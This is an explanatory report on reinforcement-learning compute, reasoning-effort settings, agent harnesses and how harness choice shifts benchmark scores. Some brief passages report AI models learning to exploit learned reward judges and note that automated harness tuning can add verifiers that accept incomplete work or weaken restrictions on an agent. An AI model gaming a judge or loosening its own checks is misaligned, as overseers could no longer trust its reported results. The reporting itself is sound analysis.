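*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also notes that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. Reinforcement learning compute can grow that fast only while it is a small share of the total. Starting at 3.75% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 37.5%, and a second brings it to 3.75 times pretraining compute. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. The rapid early growth may help explain why capability trends steepened when reasoning models arrived.

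Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying what additional compute buys. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped function of compute, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In a made-up example with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the model scores 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000, so the first tripling of compute adds 10 points and the second adds 6.

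In the study's largest reinforcement learning run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. The ceiling, where the curve levels off, depended on the recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about two points. Recipes that looked better at small budgets sometimes had lower ceilings. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who changes the recipe or the model therefore needs to fit a new curve.

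The test problems in that work came from the same collection as the training problems, and nearly all were mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tests. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 updates, fitted curves, and then continued training to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute. They compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling.

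Both curves fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports log-linear gains with more training steps, and smooth improvement on tasks outside the training set. The middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line, so neither result rules out gains levelling off later. The published checks also reach only about two to three times the compute used to fit the curves, while compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

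Researchers also disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only made the model more consistent, pass@1 would rise and pass@1024 would not. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often, especially in mathematics, where pass@1024 frequently fell. But on a planning task the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

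They then compared the methods behind the answers. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used one that was absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts could easily miss a rare method, so this doesn't prove that those methods were new. Their theory shows that pass@1024 can rise when training only makes rare methods more common. Whether a method is new or was just rare matters little to most users, because a method that appears once in a thousand attempts is useless unless something can pick out the right attempt. It matters more for testing, because someone who gives an older model many attempts and a reliable checker may find some of the ability that seems, from single-attempt tests, to come from later training.

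### One model, many scores

A reasoning model can also do better without further training if it writes more before it answers. Developers now train models to offer a choice of how much to reason. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context limits, and the finished model has three modes: no reasoning, high reasoning and maximum reasoning. The maximum mode also adds a prompt instruction to reason exhaustively.

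The same weights therefore produce different scores at different effort settings. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at all five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
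| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

GPT-6 Astra scores nine points higher at its medium setting than at low and uses 8 million more tokens. Going from medium to maximum adds another five points but triples the tokens. The median score of comparable models is 44, so GPT-6 Astra is slightly below the median at its lowest setting and among the leaders at its highest.

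Reasoning effort raises scores more on some tests than on others. On problems from a February 2026 student mathematics competition, V4-Pro scores 31.7% without reasoning, 94.0% at high effort and 95.2% at maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real software issues, the three scores are 73.6%, 79.4% and 80.6%. The agent can run its code and read the errors in every mode, which probably makes up for much of the missing reasoning. Effort can also change which model scores higher. Without reasoning, the smaller V4-Flash beats V4-Pro on the competition problems, 40.8% to 31.7%, but at high effort V4-Pro leads by two points.

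Higher effort settings don't always improve results. V4-Pro scores slightly lower at maximum effort than at high effort on one tool-use test, and The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* warns that higher settings can cost more and perform worse. Most scores in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* come from each model's highest setting, but one coding row compares Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. A reader who ignored those labels could mistake an effect of the settings for a difference between the models.

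Recording the number of tokens helps, but models differ in how much progress they make per token. During training, Meta penalises Muse Spark for long reasoning. On some tests the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Meta also offers a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, which uses more computation without making the user wait much longer. A complete report of a result therefore includes the effort setting, the tokens used and the number of parallel attempts.

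### Why gains concentrate where answers can be checked

The group-relative update needs millions of rewards that separate better answers from worse ones. A program can supply them with very little compute when the answer is a number, but it can't reliably grade an essay. A learned judge can grade essays, but Guo and colleagues found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training. For tasks without a reliable checker, they therefore used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred updates.

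Checking also has to be fast. Software can be tested automatically, but the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1, and R1 improved little on V3 at those tasks. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified. V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained with its platform for running large numbers of agents, scores up to 80.6%, though much else had changed.

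Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress since reasoning models arrived on three of four measures, all of them weighted towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. In this test, models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. The tasks are also scored automatically, so easy checking can't fully explain the faster progress on the other measures. Models may improve most under conditions like those they trained in, and Epoch AI notes that recent training hasn't focused on such a restricted set-up. The evidence is thin, however, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

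Skills carry over to other tasks, but not predictably. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Developers are also extending rewards to work that is hard to check. For V4, DeepSeek wrote grading criteria for such tasks, had the model itself grade the answers, and used reinforcement learning to improve its grading too. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows that large gains are possible on work that people have to judge, even if better harnesses explain part of the rise.

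### Testing a model outside its training conditions

Each change of recipe has also changed how to get the best results from a model. Few-shot examples were the standard way to test GPT-3, but they consistently lowered R1's scores, and DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly instead. An evaluator who kept using few-shot prompts to make the comparison fair would have underestimated R1.

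The performance of a model trained with tools depends partly on how the harness passes messages to it. In a tool-using task, V4 keeps all its earlier reasoning in the context, so it can build on conclusions it reached many steps before. In ordinary conversation, the software discards that reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. Some harnesses, including Terminus, send tool results to the model as user messages. V4's software may then treat the task as a conversation and delete the reasoning after every step. DeepSeek recommends using V4 without reasoning in such harnesses, so the harness can determine which of the model's modes a tester can measure.

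Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar problem. If a harness edits the instructions, the tool list or an earlier message, the next request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the service drop the affected reasoning instead. If the harness switches to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, the service removes that reasoning, by default without notice. A tester could then record a low score for a model that had lost its earlier reasoning halfway through the task.

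## What does a harness do, and how have harnesses changed?

A model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file, run a script or keep notes between calls, so the harness does those things for it. Early harnesses were little more than a prompt and a few lines of code. The largest in 2026 coordinate a thousand copies of a model for more than a day.

### The basic loop

Most agent harnesses run some version of this loop:

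```
context = system prompt + tool definitions + task
repeat until the step or token budget runs out:
    if context is nearly full:
        context = shorten(context)
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains tool calls:
        for each call:
            if the rules allow it:  result = run(call)
            otherwise:              result = "not allowed"
            add result to context
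    else if the checks pass:
        return reply
    else:
        add the failed check to context
return whatever work exists
```

The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as when to ask for permission. The tool definitions give each tool's name, purpose and inputs. One tool may start a sub-agent, a second run of the same loop with its own context.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop as a feedback system:

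aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ)), sₜ₊₁ = C(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is everything on record at step t, c(sₜ) is the part of it that the harness shows the model, and π is the model, which produces the action aₜ. The result of the action is oₜ, and C is the harness's rule for updating the record. Harnesses differ in c and C, so the same weights can produce different actions in the same situation.

### Where each part can fail

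A system prompt can assume the wrong setting. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with no user to reply, many runs ended with the model offering to do more, such as committing its changes. People mostly use Codex interactively, which may explain these offers.

Tools can return too much output or too little. A command that prints a 50,000-line log may fill the context by itself. In one of METR's tasks, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so those queries gave it no information.

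The context fills up quickly in long tasks. Willison notes that context limits have generally stayed around a million tokens, and that models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000. An agent that adds 3,000 tokens per step passes 200,000 after 67 steps. The harness can then truncate the context by deleting the oldest messages, or have the model write a summary to replace them. It can also keep notes in files or a database for the model to look up later. Truncation may delete the original instructions, a summary may omit a detail that seemed unimportant, and notes are useless if the model never looks them up. In the data-conversion task described earlier, a summary might leave out that one source puts the day before the month. Sixty steps later, the agent could break a working script while trying to correct it.

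Checks matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 300-step task 5% of the time. If checks let it correct four out of five mistakes, it would finish the 300-step task 55% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which real ones aren't, so they only illustrate the effect. A weak check can pass incorrect work, and a retry that adds no new information often fails in the same way.

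Sub-agents save space in the main agent's context. One might read 160,000 tokens of code and return only a 500-token answer. But the sub-agent starts with only the instructions it receives, and the main agent can't easily check what the answer leaves out.

Finally, the stopping rule can end a run too early or let it waste its budget. *Self-Harness* (2026) shows a run that ended without producing the answer file the task required. Newer models can still stop too early, and Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on turns that end before the work is done.

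### From prompts to coding agents

The few-shot prompts of 2020 and the chain-of-thought prompts of 2022 needed almost no software, because the user supplied the context once and the model answered once. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, which prompted models with examples that alternated between reasoning, actions such as searches, and their results. Software ran each action the model wrote and added the real result before the model continued. This let a model look up a fact halfway through an answer, or search again if the first search found nothing.

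AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, let GPT-4 work more autonomously. It gave the model a broad goal and had it set its own sub-tasks, save notes and, if the user allowed, continue without approval for each step. It often got stuck repeating the same steps, which fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that a 2023 version of GPT-4 frequently repeated failed actions.

In 2024, Princeton researchers released SWE-agent, which gave models better tools. Its file viewer showed about 100 lines at a time, its search command returned short lists, and its edit command rejected changes that broke a file's syntax. Other developers that year gave the agent less freedom. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) lists their prescribed workflows for repairing software, along with harnesses that run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

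Each harness still needed its own connection to each tool, so 10 harnesses and 50 tools could require 500 connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. With it, the same 10 harnesses and 50 tools need only 60 connectors, one for each harness and each tool. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025.

Coding harnesses became mainstream products in 2025. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dates the preview of Anthropic's Claude Code to February of that year and the launch of Codex as a command-line tool to April. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a sophisticated file editor. Claude Code's main agent also runs a simple loop, but it can start sub-agents to search code or plan. Both harnesses have elaborate prompts that tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

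### Teams of agents

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released products for managing teams of agents (Ars Technica, *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing*, 2026). In Anthropic's version, a lead agent delegates work to other agents that run in parallel (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). Ars Technica noted that no independent evaluation had yet confirmed that such tools had a reliable advantage.

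Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler able to build the Linux operating system, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of $20,000. But agents didn't organise themselves well without help. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let agents share a project without assigned roles, they made small, safe changes and none took on the large, difficult tasks. Cursor then divided the work between a planner, an executor with overall responsibility, workers and a judge. One of its early swarms peaked at about 1,000 saved changes per hour. Its teams later outgrew ordinary version-control software, so Cursor built its own to handle about 1,000 changes per second.

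### How a team formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents directed by one Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, rewriting it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used roughly 6 billion output tokens.

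Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University designed. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how this divides the work. An agent can prove a statement while assuming others that nobody has proved yet. Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A and B:

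1. An agent submits a proof of T that assumes A and B. Lean checks this step immediately, and A and B become open tasks.
2. A second agent proves A in a separate file, without having to load or recompile the proof of T.
3. A third agent finds B too hard and splits it into two smaller lemmas, which other agents prove.
4. The platform then marks B as proved, and therefore T as well.

No one can edit a statement after submitting it, so a finished proof of A will always fit the proof of T. Agents used the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on, so no one had to plan the whole project in advance.

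The agents also reviewed one another's statements, because Lean can check a proof but not whether a statement is worth trying to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. Before anyone had spent time on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had checked only by argument. People occasionally set priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, and the run used about 200,000 output tokens per theorem.

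Mathematics is unusually well suited to work by teams of agents, because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each piece and a formal statement specifies exactly what other agents can rely on. In large software projects, the connections between parts are looser and change as the work proceeds. As a test, Anthropic had swarms of agents build an online fantasy game over 12 hours, and it describes coordination as much harder when agents depend on one another.

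### What has moved into the model

Models now learn in training some of what harnesses and prompts used to supply. Reasoning models no longer need a prompt to work step by step. ReAct taught the format of a tool call with examples in the prompt, but newer models learn to call tools in training. AutoGPT had to prompt GPT-4 to plan, whereas a 2026 agent often writes a plan without being told to. Meta's joint training of model and harness extends this to summarising and delegating.

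Old aids can hinder a model once it has these skills. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and found at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway, perhaps because it was following the checklist too closely. Anthropic's prompting guide for Fable 5.2 includes advice on instructions written for earlier models.

In November 2026, Martin and colleagues reported a second formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running an early version of Fable 5.2, finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first. The harness supplied general tools, including a command line, a file editor, a shared code repository and a database. The agents organised the details themselves and used the database to claim tasks and share notes.

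This suggests that the newer model needed less specialised support, but other differences could also explain the result. The agents started with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the first formalisation, so part of the planning was already done. The team was also much larger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their case studies, where the models and the harness improved at the same time.

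Harnesses have also gained new functions. In earlier tests with about 100 agents on one machine, Martin and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the 1,000-agent run, they therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue.

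Zhang and colleagues argue that better models won't make harnesses unnecessary. They point out that Claude Code's developers redesigned its components as models improved, but did not remove them. Their claim that an agent's response to errors depends on the harness and doesn't improve with the model is too strong, because a better model can choose to run another test or reread its notes. Models can therefore take over judgement from the harness, but software outside the model still has to store files, enforce permissions and merge the work of different agents, because weights can't do these things.

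As a result, forecasters can easily count the same improvement twice. For example, a planning prompt might add ten points to an older model's score, but adding ten points to a newer model's score would be a mistake if that model had already learned to plan in training.

### Models that improve harnesses

A harness tuned for one model may not suit the next. *RRSI* (2026) notes that developers do most of this tuning by hand and repeat it for each model release. Researchers are therefore trying to automate it. Typically, a model reads the records of failed runs, edits the harness and tests the result.

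In *Self-Harness*, the model that does the tasks also proposes changes to its own harness. Software then tests each change and keeps it only if performance doesn't get worse. The pass rate rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The weights stayed the same, so the gains came from the harness, though some edits may have addressed quirks of the benchmarks.

Evo-Bench measures how well different models can improve a harness. Nine models each worked on a harness for the same worker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting with a minimal one that could only run commands and submit an answer. Each had 160 practice tasks and was limited to 20 rounds of changes, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. Huang and colleagues then tested each final harness on 448 other tasks. The table shows selected scores. The human-made row uses a specialised harness for each area.

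| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Improved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Human-made | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best automated harness came within about a point of the human-made ones overall. However, about 13 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point gain came from search, where much of its work was adding the web-search and page-reading tools that the starting harness lacked. Its harness beat the human-made one on general tasks by only two tasks out of 64, and Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also chose tasks whose scores responded to changes in the harness, so the gains would probably be smaller on a random selection of tasks.

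Several models found a good design early and then made it worse. A rule that rejects harmful changes, like the one in *Self-Harness*, might prevent some of this. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had a basic design, with a context that only grew and a verifier that approved everything. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* found that larger sets of practice tasks did not consistently produce better harnesses.

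Huang and colleagues repeated the process with two other worker models, developing a new harness for each, and the overall score rose each time. This shows that the method works for several models, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the harnesses transfer between models. One of the new harnesses raised GLM-5.2's overall score but lowered its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

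Automated tuning can also improve a score in undesirable ways. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new verifier may raise the pass rate by accepting incomplete solutions, and that a cheaper tool format may weaken restrictions on what an agent can do. Tuning also has limits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that no harness can compensate when a task is too complex for the underlying model.

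Within that ceiling, automation could shorten the wait between a model's release and a harness that suits it. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500 per run in Evo-Bench, but GLM-5.2 reached an overall score of 43.5 for less than $40. At those prices, a developer could tune a harness within two days of a release, so a launch-day score might understate what the same weights can do by the end of the week.

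## How much does the harness change a test score?

Published estimates of the harness's effect range from nothing measurable to nearly 50 percentage points. Most of the large estimates come from comparisons in which one harness ran out of room, suited the tasks badly, or had been tuned on the test. When two well-built harnesses run the same model on ordinary coding tasks, the difference is usually under five points and hard to tell from chance. The difference can be much larger for some models, but researchers can't yet predict which ones.

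### Where the large figures come from

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. One of the two figures they cite comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with no change of model. The harness started with a command line as its only tool, and other copies of GPT-5.4 then tuned it over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. The 77.0% is the score of the best round.

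The tuning used the same 89 tasks as the final score, so some edits may help only on those tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500. Three other models gained 5 to 10 points with the harness, but those gains were again measured on Terminal-Bench.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried the method with separate tasks for tuning and testing. On the 34 tasks kept out of the tuning, three models averaged 63.2% both before and after. However, 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points, and the study used a smaller budget than Lin and colleagues and switched off a component that looks up existing harnesses. Repeated attempts were a better use of the compute. On the full benchmark, letting a model make five attempts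 with the original harness and pick the one it judged best raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while tuning the harness without access to the tests gave 67.4%.

The other figure is a difference of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. It comes from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a December 2025 newsletter, which reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are maximums for two models, and Epoch adds that the harness affects weaker models more. Today's best models can't gain that much on this test, because the top eight in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) all score between 93% and 97% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness.

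Even larger gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one harness. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. SWE-agent was built to repair software, while the general-purpose harness requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search.

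Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT analysed 18 models from this leaderboard. The benchmark and the price of the run together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the name of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the name of the model. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold reduction is equivalent to about two years of progress.

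That finding is about value for money, not ability. Stronger models tend to cost more, so a regression that controls for price removes part of the difference between models. Most of the harnesses were also designed for the one benchmark they appear on. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such harnesses may be overfitted, and that the study's results depend on the general-purpose harness used as a baseline. The analysis shows that a specialised harness can beat a generic one by a wide margin, but it is much weaker evidence about how much the choice between two good harnesses matters.

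### Running out of room

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one harness. In the plain configuration, the model sees the whole conversation in order, and the run stops when the context window is full. The managed configuration shortens older tool results once the window is half full, but keeps the newest four intact. It also warns the model when it is repeating itself and prevents a few common command errors, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of context management alone. The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in each configuration.

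| Context window (tokens) | Plain | Managed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The managed configuration adds 17 points in the smallest context window and none in the largest. Three other models also solved more tasks with it in the smallest window. Part of the gain comes from doing more work, since the managed runs continued after the plain ones had stopped and used about twice as many prompt tokens. A 2026 model with a million-token window would be limited by its context window only on much longer tasks.

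A restrictive starting point also explains much of the result of Zhang and colleagues' own experiment. They ran three models in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

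The design made a result like this likely. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that a leaderboard ranked almost level, and their weakest harness had no retries and no way to shorten the context. Even their strongest harness wasn't very strong. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in it, while Lin and colleagues got 75.2% from the same model on the full benchmark with only a command line. The set-ups differ in other ways, including the 50-step limit that Zhang and colleagues imposed, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the difference between the harnesses. But it suggests the experiment mostly measured how much a poor harness can be improved.

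### Two good harnesses

METR has compared its own general harnesses with the products that developers build for their models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared a plain loop based on ReAct with Claude Code. For GPT-5, it compared Triframe with Codex. Before every action in Triframe, one sub-agent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that only the top-rated action runs.

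METR then checked how much the results depended on chance by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and recalculating both time horizons each time. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of these samples, which is close to a coin toss. Codex had the longer one in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference, which METR thinks probably isn't huge. It doubts that even the version of GPT-5 made for Codex would have more than twice the horizon.

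Claude Code and Codex normally work with a user who can correct them, but METR's tasks have no user. This explains their failure to win better than a small token budget does, since raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. The comparison may therefore understate how much the two products add in ordinary work.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found similarly small differences when it tested two models with three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 between 38% and 46%. The largest gap, 8 points, is a difference of four tasks.

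Neither of these studies measured how much a score changes when nothing changes. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs exactly. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an exact repeat changed the result of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the harness also changed 13%. Changing the model changed 26%. (All three figures are medians.)

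On a larger set of up to 445 easier tasks, pass rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. The extra tokens apparently made no difference on these tasks.

A single run can easily mislead. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, two of them were 3.4 points apart, and that difference would have passed a significance test if the second run had been the only one. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Small studies like Vats and Golev's therefore can't show that harnesses don't matter, and many of the gains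 developers advertise could be noise.

### When the best harness depends on the model

An average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Harness P | Harness Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% |
| Model B | 52% | 70% |

Suppose harness P cuts off long replies and harness Q lets the model finish them. Model A writes short replies, so it scores 60% in P and 62% in Q. Model B writes longer ones and loses much of its work in P, so it scores 52% in P and 70% in Q. A therefore leads by 8 points in P, and B leads by 8 in Q. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the harness depends on the model. The interaction here is 16 points, the difference between B's 18-point gain from Q and A's 2-point gain. Both models average 61%, so neither is better overall. Yet someone who compared a published score for A in P with a later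 one for B in Q would see 10 points of progress, and with the harnesses swapped they would see a 10-point decline.

Something similar happened in Liu and Han's tests. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, likely because of a cap on the length of replies. Claude Code asks the model to continue when a reply reaches the cap, but OpenCode doesn't. 34 of OpenCode's runs ended that way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, and it kept that lead in a second run. On the easier tasks, the model scored about the same in both harnesses.

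METR's preliminary results also suggest that the better harness depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in the plain loop and GPT-5 in Triframe. Wang and colleagues found the clearest example of this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games with no instructions. They compared each developer's own coding harness with a simplified version of VISTA, a harness made for visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in Claude Code and 43.3 in the games harness, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 in Codex and 21.1 in the games harness. Opus's score was almost ten times Terra's in the coding harnesses, but only about twice Terra's in the games harness.

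The effect of a harness can also depend on the kind of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Overall, the vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. With Opus, the vendor's harness scored 9 points lower on repairs to existing software and 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

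Training may create some of these interactions. Liu and Han cite experiments in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gains a similar advantage by developing Claude and Claude Code together. If so, the advantage is small on repository repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points.

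### The difference in cost

In Vats and Golev's most dramatic result, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest of their three harnesses. The ratio is probably far too high. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at roughly 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns, which is too few to hold the instructions and history that a harness normally resends at every turn. OpenCode's figure works out at about 26,000 per turn, which is plausible. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev used each harness's own count, and they mention accounting differences as one possible cause of the gap.

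Arjmandi made a mistake of this kind and corrected it. Some developers' software counts cached tokens as input tokens and some doesn't, but Arjmandi's program treated all the counts alike. This overstated the cost of the neutral harness by a factor of roughly five to eight. After the correction, the neutral harness cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the vendors' harnesses, though for Opus, missing records make it uncertain which harness cost more.

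Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's own token counts and one price list per model. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending on GLM did not detectably improve its pass rate. The best current estimate is that costs differ by a factor of up to about four between production coding harnesses. When a tester fixes the budget in advance, a difference in cost can also change the score, because the more expensive harness gets fewer steps.

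### A first test can understate a new kind of model

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first released reasoning model. In METR's existing harness, it performed much worse than GPT-4o, an older non-reasoning model. METR's staff then spent four days adapting the harness, after which o1-preview matched the best public model on the same tests, with no change to its weights. METR originally used Triframe, the harness with advisers and raters, for this model.

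Nearly every frontier model was a reasoning model within two years, but anyone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the new training made models worse at acting as agents.

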